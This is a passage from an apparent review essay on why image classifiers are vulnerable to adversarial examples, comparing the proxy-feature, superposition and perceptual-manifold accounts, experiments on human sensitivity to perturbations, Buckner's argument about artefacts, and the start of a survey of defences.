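where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and the sum runs over all the other features. The overlap between two directions, fᵢ · fⱼ, is 0 at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The second term is interference. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, and the network can subtract a threshold to remove what is left.

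An attacker can make it large. Suppose a "dog" feature shares a layer with 800 others, half of which overlap with it by 0.05 and half by −0.05. (If all 801 features have to fit into about 270 dimensions, typical overlaps can't be much smaller than this.) An ordinary picture without a dog might fully activate 16 of the others. Their effects on the dog reading mostly cancel, leaving about 0.05 × √16 = 0.2, which a threshold of 0.5 removes. Now an attacker activates each of the 400 positively overlapping features by just 0.05. Together they add

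400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1

to the dog reading, as much as a real dog would, although no feature has changed by more than a twentieth of its full strength.

The sum works like the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account and the sum of the 400 faint measurements in the artificial task. But those measurements were evidence for the label, whereas these 400 features may have nothing to do with dogs. They might be wheels, leaves and window frames, which people also use to recognize things, and they affect the dog reading only because of where the network stores them. If attacks work this way, a network could be vulnerable without relying on any proxy.

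### Changing superposition, changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. Their toy model is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct all 100. It learns to store more than 20 features only when most are absent at any one time, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often each feature was present. They trained 30 of these models, with features present between 10 and 100 per cent of the time, and attacked each one by changing its input by a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

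This intervention changes the data as well as the network, because when features are rarer, each input contains fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis reply that having fewer features in each input should, if anything, make a model look more robust. They also tested the reverse direction by adversarially training models at the same range of settings. These models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so which features overlap seems to matter as well as how many.

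Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they varied robustness instead. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes, and estimated superposition using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features in a large dictionary. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for the difference.

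The proxy-feature explanation suggests that adversarial training may reduce superposition only as a by-product. If the training makes a network drop many faint patterns, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct, but the robustness would come from the network no longer relying on those patterns.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features an attack activates. In the network's last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many overlapping features. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, so unfamiliar inputs might activate extra features for reasons other than overlap.

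*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. It estimates how many features a network uses by applying information theory to the output of sparse autoencoders. Adversarial training lowers this number on hard tasks that strain the network's capacity, but raises it on simple tasks that leave capacity to spare. A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features, which is difficult to explain if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability everywhere.

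### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied classification directly. In their artificial task, every input is evidence for exactly one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct answer after each attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The network had to pass all the evidence through a narrow layer whose width they chose.

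When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With the layer kept at two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes rose from two to eight. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0 to 33.5 per cent. In this task, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable even though the data contains no proxy features, since each input counts only towards its own class.

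They also derived the best attack. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker should change each part of it in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The toy network is linear, so the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and an attack that follows the gradient has to match it whether or not features overlap.

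When the inputs varied independently, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the researchers tied inputs together in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When they linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours tended to be active together, nearly every run produced the same arrangement and 98 per cent transferred. So the data matter here too, but in a different way from the proxy-feature explanation. They determine which features occur together, and the network learns to keep those features from interfering with each other.

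Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. If overlaps shape attacks, an attack that changes the model's prediction from truck to car should also raise or lower the scores of unrelated classes, such as ship and horse, in a pattern predictable from the overlaps. The third column of the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects on these other classes. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

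| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Match with predicted side effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is very narrow. Networks without a narrow layer showed the same pattern when the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the match between the overlaps and the side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

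Robust accuracy, however, hardly depends on the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that a shortage of capacity isn't the cause, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall along with clean accuracy. But the same figures are also evidence against overlap in the final layer as the main cause, since that overlap fell by four-fifths and the networks were still almost as easy to fool. Robust accuracy dropped slightly as a share of clean accuracy, from 20 to about 15 per cent. Earlier layers, which this experiment didn't change, might still hold many overlapping features. The researchers claim only that superposition can cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

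### Interference and the relabelling experiment

Any alternative to the proxy-feature account has to explain why models trained on adversarially perturbed, relabelled images can classify ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are each useful, but they didn't test this interpretation.

In the dog example, suppose an attacker can adjust every feature directly, but has an L2 limit on the total change. The most efficient attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with "dog", raising the 400 features that overlap positively and lowering the 400 that overlap negatively. The dog feature overlaps with itself by 1, so it adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the reading, while the other features together add 800 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2. A third of the effect is therefore real evidence of a dog. A new network could learn from that third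 if the experimenters chose the labels at random, even if the rest came only from how the original network happened to store its features.

With fixed targets, a new network that had only robust features to learn from would link them to the wrong classes and fail on ordinary images, as happened with the robust features Goh tested. In the real experiment, the new network gave the correct label far more often than the shifted one. Interference among features that each survive the attack can't easily explain this result, so the attack must have reversed some features that predict the label.

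Those features might still be tied to things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

### Fragile pieces of meaningful features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that this happens often. It distinguishes patterns tied to visible parts of an object from statistical artefacts that happen to predict the label but are independent of anything people would recognise. Either could look like noise in a perturbation.

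To tell them apart, the researchers trained classifiers on relabelled images, where mainly non-robust features are useful. They then tested these classifiers on robustified images, built to preserve only the features of an adversarially trained network. If non-robust features were independent artefacts, what the classifiers had learned should not help them classify these images.

On nine classes of ImageNet animals, classifiers trained with random targets were right 24 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how robust the network used to build the test images was. Guessing would give about 11 per cent. With fixed targets, which teach a classifier to associate robust features with the wrong class, accuracy was still 22 to 24 per cent. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker. The random-target classifier scored 21 to 23 per cent and the fixed-target one only 11 to 14, where guessing would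 give 10. Across both datasets, ordinary classifiers scored 47 to 80 per cent on the same test images.

These results support a link between fragile and robust features, but they don't show that the fragile features are noses or whiskers. The classifiers may have responded to fine details that accompany a visible shape in the test images rather than to recognisable parts of it.

The same study found that attacks designed for a slightly robust network transfer better to other networks. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class hardly ever transferred from a standard network, but they succeeded far more often when the source network had undergone adversarial training with a small L2 limit of about 1/16. The researchers suggest that one standard network may rely on a dog's nose and another on some other small part, while a slightly robust network relies on broader patterns that most networks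 share. Transfer declined again when the source network was much more robust.

If this is right, a proxy feature and a human-relevant feature can be two ways of measuring the same thing. People use whiskers to recognise a cat, while a network might use a weighted sum of hundreds of slight brightness differences that tracks whiskers in ordinary photographs. The sum is a proxy feature even though it tracks a human-relevant one. The signal comes from the data, but the way the network measures it makes it fragile.

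### Counting the dimensions of "cat"

A third approach looks at everything a network would classify as a cat, rather than at individual features. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that it assigns to that class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They argue that this set fills so much of the space of possible images that every photograph lies close to it.

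Nobody can list the whole set, so they sampled it. They started from an image of pure random noise, followed the gradient to raise the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped once it passed 90 per cent. After repeating this up to a million times, they measured how much the resulting images varied in each direction. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, the number of dimensions is

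(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This formula, called the participation ratio, gives 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others. If they vary in two directions with variances of 9 and 1, it gives only 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of zero, the set had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while the photographs in a class had about 10. For the most robust networks, the set had about 250, still far more than the photographs. A second method, which estimates dimensions from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the standard network and about 20 for photographs.

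A simple model shows why the number of dimensions could matter. If the set were a randomly placed ellipsoid, each dimension it lacked would add 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. For a 250-dimensional set, that squared distance would be at least (3,072 − 250)/6 ≈ 470, while the missing dimensions of a 3,060-dimensional set would contribute only 2. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, farther from random noise. They found the same trends on ImageNet. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, but nearly all the others looked like noise.

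The high figure for the standard network partly reflects how the researchers took the samples. If a tiny change to random noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples will still be almost pure noise. By the same formula, a million images of pure noise would score about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network. The measurement therefore shows that images confidently classified as cats lie very close to almost any noise image, which largely restates the vulnerability it is meant to explain. If the researchers had started from photographs, the samples would have stayed close to the photographs and the figure would probably have been much lower. They checked that distances from photographs and from noise rise and fall together across networks, but they didn't report the dimension of samples started from photographs.

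The correlation with distance has the same problem, since samples pushed only a short way stay close to their starting points and remain as varied as the noise they came from. The 90 per cent confidence threshold may also affect the comparison, because it pushes robust networks further beyond their normal range. Standard networks are often at least 95 per cent confident about photographs, while robust ones are typically 60 to 70 per cent confident.

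Even a real correlation across 18 networks wouldn't show which property causes the other. Adversarial training could make a network robust in some other way and reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect. Robustness also doesn't always come with fewer dimensions. One network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent had 3,016 dimensions for "frog", almost as many as the standard network. In the artificial task with 400 faint measurements, a classifier that uses only the coarse cue accepts every input where that cue is positive. That set has as many dimensions as the whole space, yet the classifier withstands the attack. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how far away a set is.

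They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. They counted an image as a match for a caption if its similarity score was at least 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the set of matching images had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave almost the same result.

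The problem therefore isn't limited to networks trained on class labels. But the meaningless caption suggests the measure reflects how easily CLIP's output can be steered in general, rather than its concept of a bedroom. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against simple captions and wouldn't qualify for the set.

Salvatore and colleagues use their results to argue against the account of Ilyas and colleagues. They say that if vulnerability came only from non-robust features, it would be hard to explain why robust networks shrink the whole set instead of only ignoring particular features. But ignoring those features could itself shrink the set. A network that responds only to broad shapes will not be confident that noise is a horse until the attacker has added horse-like shapes to it, and images that all contain roughly the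 same shapes vary in fewer directions than pure noise.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct test would be to list the internal features that an ordinary attack activates, then check whether they predict the target class in unaltered photographs. If the attack exploits proxies, they should predict it. If the attack works purely through interference, many of them should be unrelated to the class. Gorton and Lewis counted the activated features but didn't check whether they predict the class.

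Whether attacks transfer between networks could provide another test. Stevinson and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of images. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of the classes in the narrow layer varied at random between training runs. Attacks should transfer poorly between such networks if transfer depends on a shared arrangement, but they should still transfer if the networks share proxies.

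Researchers could also change the data and the network separately. Ordinary training on robustified images gives some robustness against small attacks, as the proxy-feature explanation predicts. Superposition could explain this only if those networks also store fewer features per dimension, which an autoencoder could estimate. Conversely, researchers could keep the images the same and reduce the overlap between features in every layer, not only the last. To test the geometric account, they would need to shrink a network's perceptual manifolds without adversarial training and check whether it becomes more robust.

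Most versions of these accounts are compatible with reliance on proxies. Entanglement describes what many of the proxies are. The dimension measurements describe which images a network accepts, and a network could come to accept them by learning faint predictive patterns. Superposition could make such patterns easier to exploit by letting an attacker reach one feature through many others. Only the strongest form of the superposition account competes with the proxy-feature explanation. It holds that the features an attacker changes are unrelated to the target class, which the fixed-target result makes unlikely for ordinary attacks. This form better fits adversarial bugs such as the ones Nakkiran constructed. If some overlaps between features differ from one training run to the next, an attack that exploits them would fool one network, but a second network trained on the attack's images would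 learn nothing useful from them.

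## How far do the features models use differ from the ones people use?

Calling a feature a proxy implies that people don't use it. So far the main evidence for this has been that attacked images look unchanged to people. This evidence is weak, because a pattern can influence someone's judgement without their noticing it. Experiments with people test the assumption directly and can also show whether models that resist attacks rely on the same features as people.

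### Perturbations shown for a fraction of a second

Anyone who looks at an attacked photograph of a cat for several seconds will call it a cat, which hides any slight influence the perturbation may have had. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. Under these conditions people make mistakes even on ordinary photographs. The 38 participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

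The researchers attacked ten convolutional networks at once, hoping that a perturbation that fooled all of them would also fool people. They gave each network a first layer that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, four times the common limit of 8/255. People could see the change but still generally recognised the object when given enough time.

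To test whether the visible perturbations caused mistakes simply by making the pictures worse, the researchers turned each one upside down before adding it to its image. The flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two other networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images, while the originals fooled those networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time.

People also made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the spread of individual scores, was 0.66, conventionally a medium-sized effect. Accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes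 they worked on.

In another part of the experiment, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40/255 per pixel and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time. This bias towards the target was significant only when they answered quickly.

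This second result is the stronger one. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still misclassified 13.5 per cent of attacked images, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls. The researchers conceded that the attack may cover the parts of an animal that identify it, while the flipped perturbation in the controls falls elsewhere in the picture. That could explain some of the extra mistakes, but hiding part of an aeroplane wouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

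### Perturbations people can study at leisure

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255 per pixel. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. Both copies showed the same object, so the visible content didn't favour either answer. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants, recruited online.

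| The two copies | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected from guessing | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cat pushed towards "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | 3 to 5 points | The attack might just sharpen or blur the picture |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One copy might look more distorted |
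| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and "cat" and "truck" stand for the several classes the researchers used.

The last comparison is the most convincing because the researchers asked both questions about the same pairs. People's choices shifted towards one copy when looking for a cat and towards the other when looking for a truck. A general preference for sharper or cleaner pictures would have favoured the same copy both times. Even with a change of 2/255, people's choices followed the attack 52 per cent of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations followed it 85.3 per cent of the time.

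### What a small bias means

Suppose that on each trial a person either registers the perturbation and answers accordingly, or guesses. A score of 52 per cent means registering it on 4 per cent of trials, since half of the guesses on the other 96 per cent would match the attack by luck. By the same calculation, the network's figure is about 71 per cent of trials. Perception is probably not all or nothing, but the calculation gives a sense of how large the gap is. An experiment with nearly 400 people, each answering about a hundred questions, can detect an influence that very rarely changes an answer.

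The bias shows that the perturbations contain something related to the target class that isn't peculiar to artificial networks. If an attack only exploited a quirk of one network, people would have no reason to see the image as slightly more cat-like. But when asked directly what a single attacked image showed, people rarely misclassified it, even with perturbations of 16/255. People are slightly sensitive to these perturbations but don't classify images by them. The patterns can therefore still count as proxies, although proxies and human-relevant features are not sharply separated.

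These perturbations are also atypical, because Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks at once and required the changes to survive rotation, resizing and shifting. Such an attack favours features that many networks share and would filter out most adversarial bugs. Elsayed and colleagues noted that perturbations made to fool more models sometimes look more meaningful to people. The experiments therefore don't show that people respond to an ordinary attack on one network.

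These results also don't establish that people respond to the same patterns that fool the networks. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with convolutional networks and with vision transformers. When people saw one of each, they more often chose the transformers' version as the better match for the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Some of the bias may therefore come from faint outlines, which people certainly use, much as robust features leaked into the relabelling experiment.

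Forcing people to choose between a few answers can also exaggerate their agreement with machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people could predict how machines would label images ranging from television static to natural photographs. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this, finding that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial clues such as colour, and it fell to near chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images in these studies were plainly artificial, so the results apply only indirectly to faint perturbations. Still, if an attack towards "sheep" makes a picture slightly greener, some people might choose that copy without seeing anything sheep-like in it.

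### What robust models respond to

If the features a model still uses after adversarial training are the ones people use, changes to an image that affect the model's output should also affect people's judgements. Tsipras and colleagues found an early sign of this when they plotted pixel gradients as images. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other recognisable parts of the object for robust ones.

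People who judge such pictures by eye may see what they hope to see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead measured whether images optimised on robust models change what people report. They used one standard ResNet-50 and three trained against L2 attacks of length 1, 3 or 10. With each network, they altered photographs of nine kinds of animal, either to make the network misclassify them or to make it output a particular wrong class. They showed each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds to participants recruited online, who then picked one of the nine animals.

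The largest changes in the main comparison had a length of 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, that is about 20/255 per value, ten times the limit used to train the most effective network. But two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people recognising an object.

About 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal when the changes had length 30 and came from the network trained at a limit of 3. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent by guessing. The standard network's perturbations had no such effect. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit, didn't work either, so the robust network's changes were an efficient way to alter what people saw. Varying the viewing time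 between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

This is strong evidence that robust networks use many features that people use. The images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attack visibly altered them. If an attack on a robust network adds cat-like features to a picture of a dog, a person who reports a cat isn't necessarily wrong.

But the match was incomplete. People needed changes about twice as large as a second, separately trained robust network did for their answers to shift as much. More robustness also didn't always bring a network closer to people. Compared with perturbations from the network trained at a limit of 3, those from the network trained at 1 affected people much less, and those from the network trained at 10 were somewhat less efficient.

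Gaziv and colleagues' method can also miss differences between people and models. It starts from features that a robust network uses as strong evidence for a class and checks whether people agree, but it doesn't search for images that people and the network would classify differently.

### Images that split pairs of robust models

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images that robust networks classify differently from people. They did this by finding images that two robust networks classify differently from each other. If one network confidently classifies an image as a lion and another as a race car, at least one of them must differ from any person who has to choose between the two. Earlier researchers had used this approach with small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they compared a standard network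 with a robust one, people tended to choose the robust network's label, but when they compared two robust networks, people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting images.

To avoid meaningless images, Reznik and colleagues searched only among pictures made by BigGAN, a network trained to generate images of ImageNet classes. They used four networks that had undergone adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 per pixel. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional, while ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. For each search, they assigned class A to one network and class B to another, then looked for an image x that minimises

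−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives to class A, and f₂(B | x) is the second network's probability for class B. The sum is small only if both networks are confident in their assigned classes. An evolutionary search generated 22 candidates at a time, scored them and used the best to guide the next round.

They did this for all six pairs of networks and all 56 ordered pairs of eight classes, including lion, frog, race car and container ship. They kept the three most divisive images for each combination, giving 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, so every image had ten judgements. Participants chose between the two classes with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

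The first two columns of numbers cover images made to produce different outputs from the named network and another network. The last column covers images made to produce different outputs from two of the other networks.

| Network | Agreement with individual choices | Same, on images the participants classified unanimously | Agreement on images made to split other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 45.3–54.5% for all four | 64.6–72.0% for all four |
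| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | | |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | | |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | | |

The majority view of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a participant's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The images were therefore clear enough for people to classify consistently. Even when participants said they were certain, the networks agreed with them only 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the time, while the majority of the other viewers agreed with them more than 92 per cent of the time.

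Reznik and colleagues also compared how confident the networks and the participants were, using a score from −1 for opposite judgements to 1 for matching ones. The two convolutional networks scored significantly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers' scores didn't differ significantly from zero.

### How the selection affects the figures

The experiment's design fixed the average agreement across all four networks at about 50 per cent, whatever participants answered. On every image, the two networks favoured opposite answers and participants could choose only between those two, so each choice agreed with exactly one network.

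The design didn't determine how that agreement would be divided between the networks. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences came from one of the networks, that network agreed with the simulated choices 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the time. So if ResNet-101 had classified images as people do, it might have matched about 86 per cent of choices, and its rivals only about 14 per cent on the images used to compare them with it. With real participants, the most uneven split for any pair was 57.9 to 42.1 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from an even one. None of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

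The 50 per cent figure shows that confident disagreements with people exist and that a search can find them, but not how common they are. The networks could still predict people's judgements better than chance in general. Two networks that each agreed with people on 99 per cent of ordinary photographs could score 50 per cent here if the search found images from the remaining 1 per cent.

The last column of the table shows that agreement was higher when a network hadn't been a target of the search. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 60.7 to 73.2. Two participants who had seen the same image agreed 81.3 per cent of the time, so at least on these images, the networks are less like a typical person than people are like one another.

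The 14-point difference is a fairer measure than the near-chance figures because the design doesn't force it. But the selection of images may have increased it. The researchers chose the images because they confused robust networks, and other robust networks are likely to share some of the same weaknesses. They didn't also select images that people disagreed about. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have comparable weaknesses, which are hard to find because experimenters can't search a person's responses as they can a network's.

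Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship, but it gives no sign that progress on robustness tests brings networks closer to human judgement.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A network may use the same features as people but weigh them differently, for instance by giving colour more weight when an image has the outline of a ship and the colouring of a frog. People and the network would then agree when the evidence for one class is strong, but disagree when it is mixed. Adversarial training also only requires stable answers close to the training photographs, so it doesn't determine where the network places the boundary between a lion and a race car in images far from any photograph.

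The type of adversarial training may also explain some of the difference. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with L2 limits, and found that those trained with a limit on each pixel were significantly worse at changing people's answers. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with the per-pixel limit, so their results may not apply to the networks that match people best.

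Neither study is evidence against the proxy-feature explanation, since a model can stop using fragile proxies and still use robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues also found that most images the robust networks confidently assigned to a class still looked like noise.

### Knowledge or artefact?

Whether a model should use the same features as people depends partly on what makes its answers correct. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, which isn't the same as a disagreement with people. For instance, whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what people think. People's judgement is usually the only standard available for a photograph of a cat, but the standard for a medical scan is the patient's condition, and a model might detect signs of it that no doctor can see.

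The philosopher Cameron Buckner took up this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a response to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. The paper starts from a puzzle posed by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing the right ones helped their ancestors survive.

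Buckner accepts that this gives people some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them. But it doesn't show that other features are unreliable, particularly in fields that evolution didn't prepare people for. His main example is protein folding, where the AI system AlphaFold outperformed the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. He speculates that such systems may succeed by using complex patterns spread along the whole protein, much like the non-robust features in images. Similarly, many birds see real colour differences in plumage that most people can't see.

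A predictive feature may also be an artefact, a pattern produced by how an instrument or a network processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a light source is, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner recalls a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a reliable sign that he was in the forest, though it wasn't part of the forest.

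Artefacts complicate the debate over whether fragility or proxy features explain adversarial examples, because the debate has mostly treated patterns as either real signal or noise. An artefact could predict labels in new images, and so pass the relabelling experiment, if those images are processed the same way.

Whether a pattern counts as an artefact can also depend on its use. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is good evidence of where the jump is and bad evidence of the signal's height. Buckner concludes that people should neither discard features they can't see nor trust them blindly, and he suggests three ways to tell which are useful:

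- classify the features that networks learn, and find out which design choices produce each kind
- compare many different learning methods, on the assumption that a feature found by all of them is less likely to be an artefact
- intervene, to see whether changing a feature changes anything else in the world

### A faint pattern on a chest X-ray

Suppose a model detects pneumonia from chest X-rays partly from a faint pattern that radiologists can't see. The pattern might come from fluid that slightly changes how the lungs absorb X-rays. It might be a trace of the portable machine that staff bring to patients too ill to walk. Or the model's own processing might turn the sharp edges of the ribs into a ripple that happens to be stronger in patients who can't breathe in fully. Any of these patterns would predict pneumonia at the hospital that supplied the data.

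| Test | Fluid in the lungs | Trace of the portable machine | Ripple made by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train very different models on the same X-rays | Most should find the pattern | Most should find it | Few should find it |
| X-ray the same patient on another machine | It stays | It disappears | It stays |
| X-ray the patient on the same machine after recovery | It fades | It stays | It may fade as breathing improves |

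Comparing models would help to expose the ripple, but it isn't enough. Models of every kind could learn the trace of the portable machine, because that trace is in the images. And a pattern that only some models find isn't necessarily an artefact, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that architectures differ in which real patterns they can learn.

Buckner's third test needs adjusting for medicine. He argues that the aura wasn't a feature of the forest because removing it, such as with medication, would not have changed the trees. But removing the pattern from an X-ray wouldn't cure pneumonia, even if fluid in the lungs caused the pattern. A medical sign is usually an effect of the disease, so the useful experiment is to change the patient's condition and see whether the sign changes too. This experiment isn't decisive on its own, since felling the trees would have ended both the flicker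 and the aura. Researchers need to vary the patient and the equipment separately, as in the last two rows of the table. Buckner allows that requiring a causal test may be too strict for some sciences.

If the pattern comes from fluid, the model has learned something about the disease that radiologists have missed, and using it isn't an error. Suppose instead that the pattern is a trace of the portable machine, which staff use for 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without. A model that looked only at the trace would be right 80 per cent of the time at that hospital. At a hospital where everybody is scanned on the same machine and half the patients have pneumonia, it would do no better than guessing. It would also keep reporting pneumonia in a recovered patient for as long as staff kept using the portable machine. The trace might help to estimate how many new arrivals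 have pneumonia, but it can't show whether a treatment is working.

Even a genuine sign of disease may be too fragile to rely on. Blur or compression could erase a faint trace of fluid, and Mouton and colleagues' tests on degraded images suggest that this is a practical risk. If the same small perturbation can reverse both the fluid pattern and the machine's trace, adversarial training penalises the model for using either.

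## How well do defences against fragility work?

Adversarial training makes a model stop using fragile patterns, including useful ones. This loss is unnecessary if models fail only because they respond erratically to slightly altered versions of images they otherwise classify well. Engineers could then keep every feature a model has learned and either correct its responses to those altered images or block attacked images before they reach it.

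The artificial task shows when this would work. In its fragile version, the classifier gave a huge weight to a useless input with a standard deviation of 0.001. An attack that shifts this input by 0.3 moves it 300 standard deviations, so a detector would flag it, and resetting the input to zero would undo the attack without losing any useful information. The attack on the 400 faint measurements is different because it leaves them looking like ordinary measurements from the other class.

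| Defence | What goes in | What it does | If the fault is fragility | If the perturbation contains real signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoothing** | A model | Makes its output change more gradually | Isolated errors disappear | The smoother model can still use the faint patterns |
| **Purification** | An image that may have been attacked | Rebuilds it to look more natural, then classifies it | The perturbation disappears and the evidence stays | Removing the faint patterns also removes evidence |
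| **Detection** | An image, often with the model's internal response to it | Rejects it if it seems abnormal | Attacked images stand out | Attacked images partly resemble real images of the wrong class |
| **Certification** | A model and one image | Calculates a distance within which the answer can't change | Large distances at little cost in accuracy | The guarantee holds, but large distances cost accuracy |

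### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look successful just by making the gradient useless to the attacker, an effect called gradient masking. The model still misclassifies the same nearby images, but the attacker doesn't find them.

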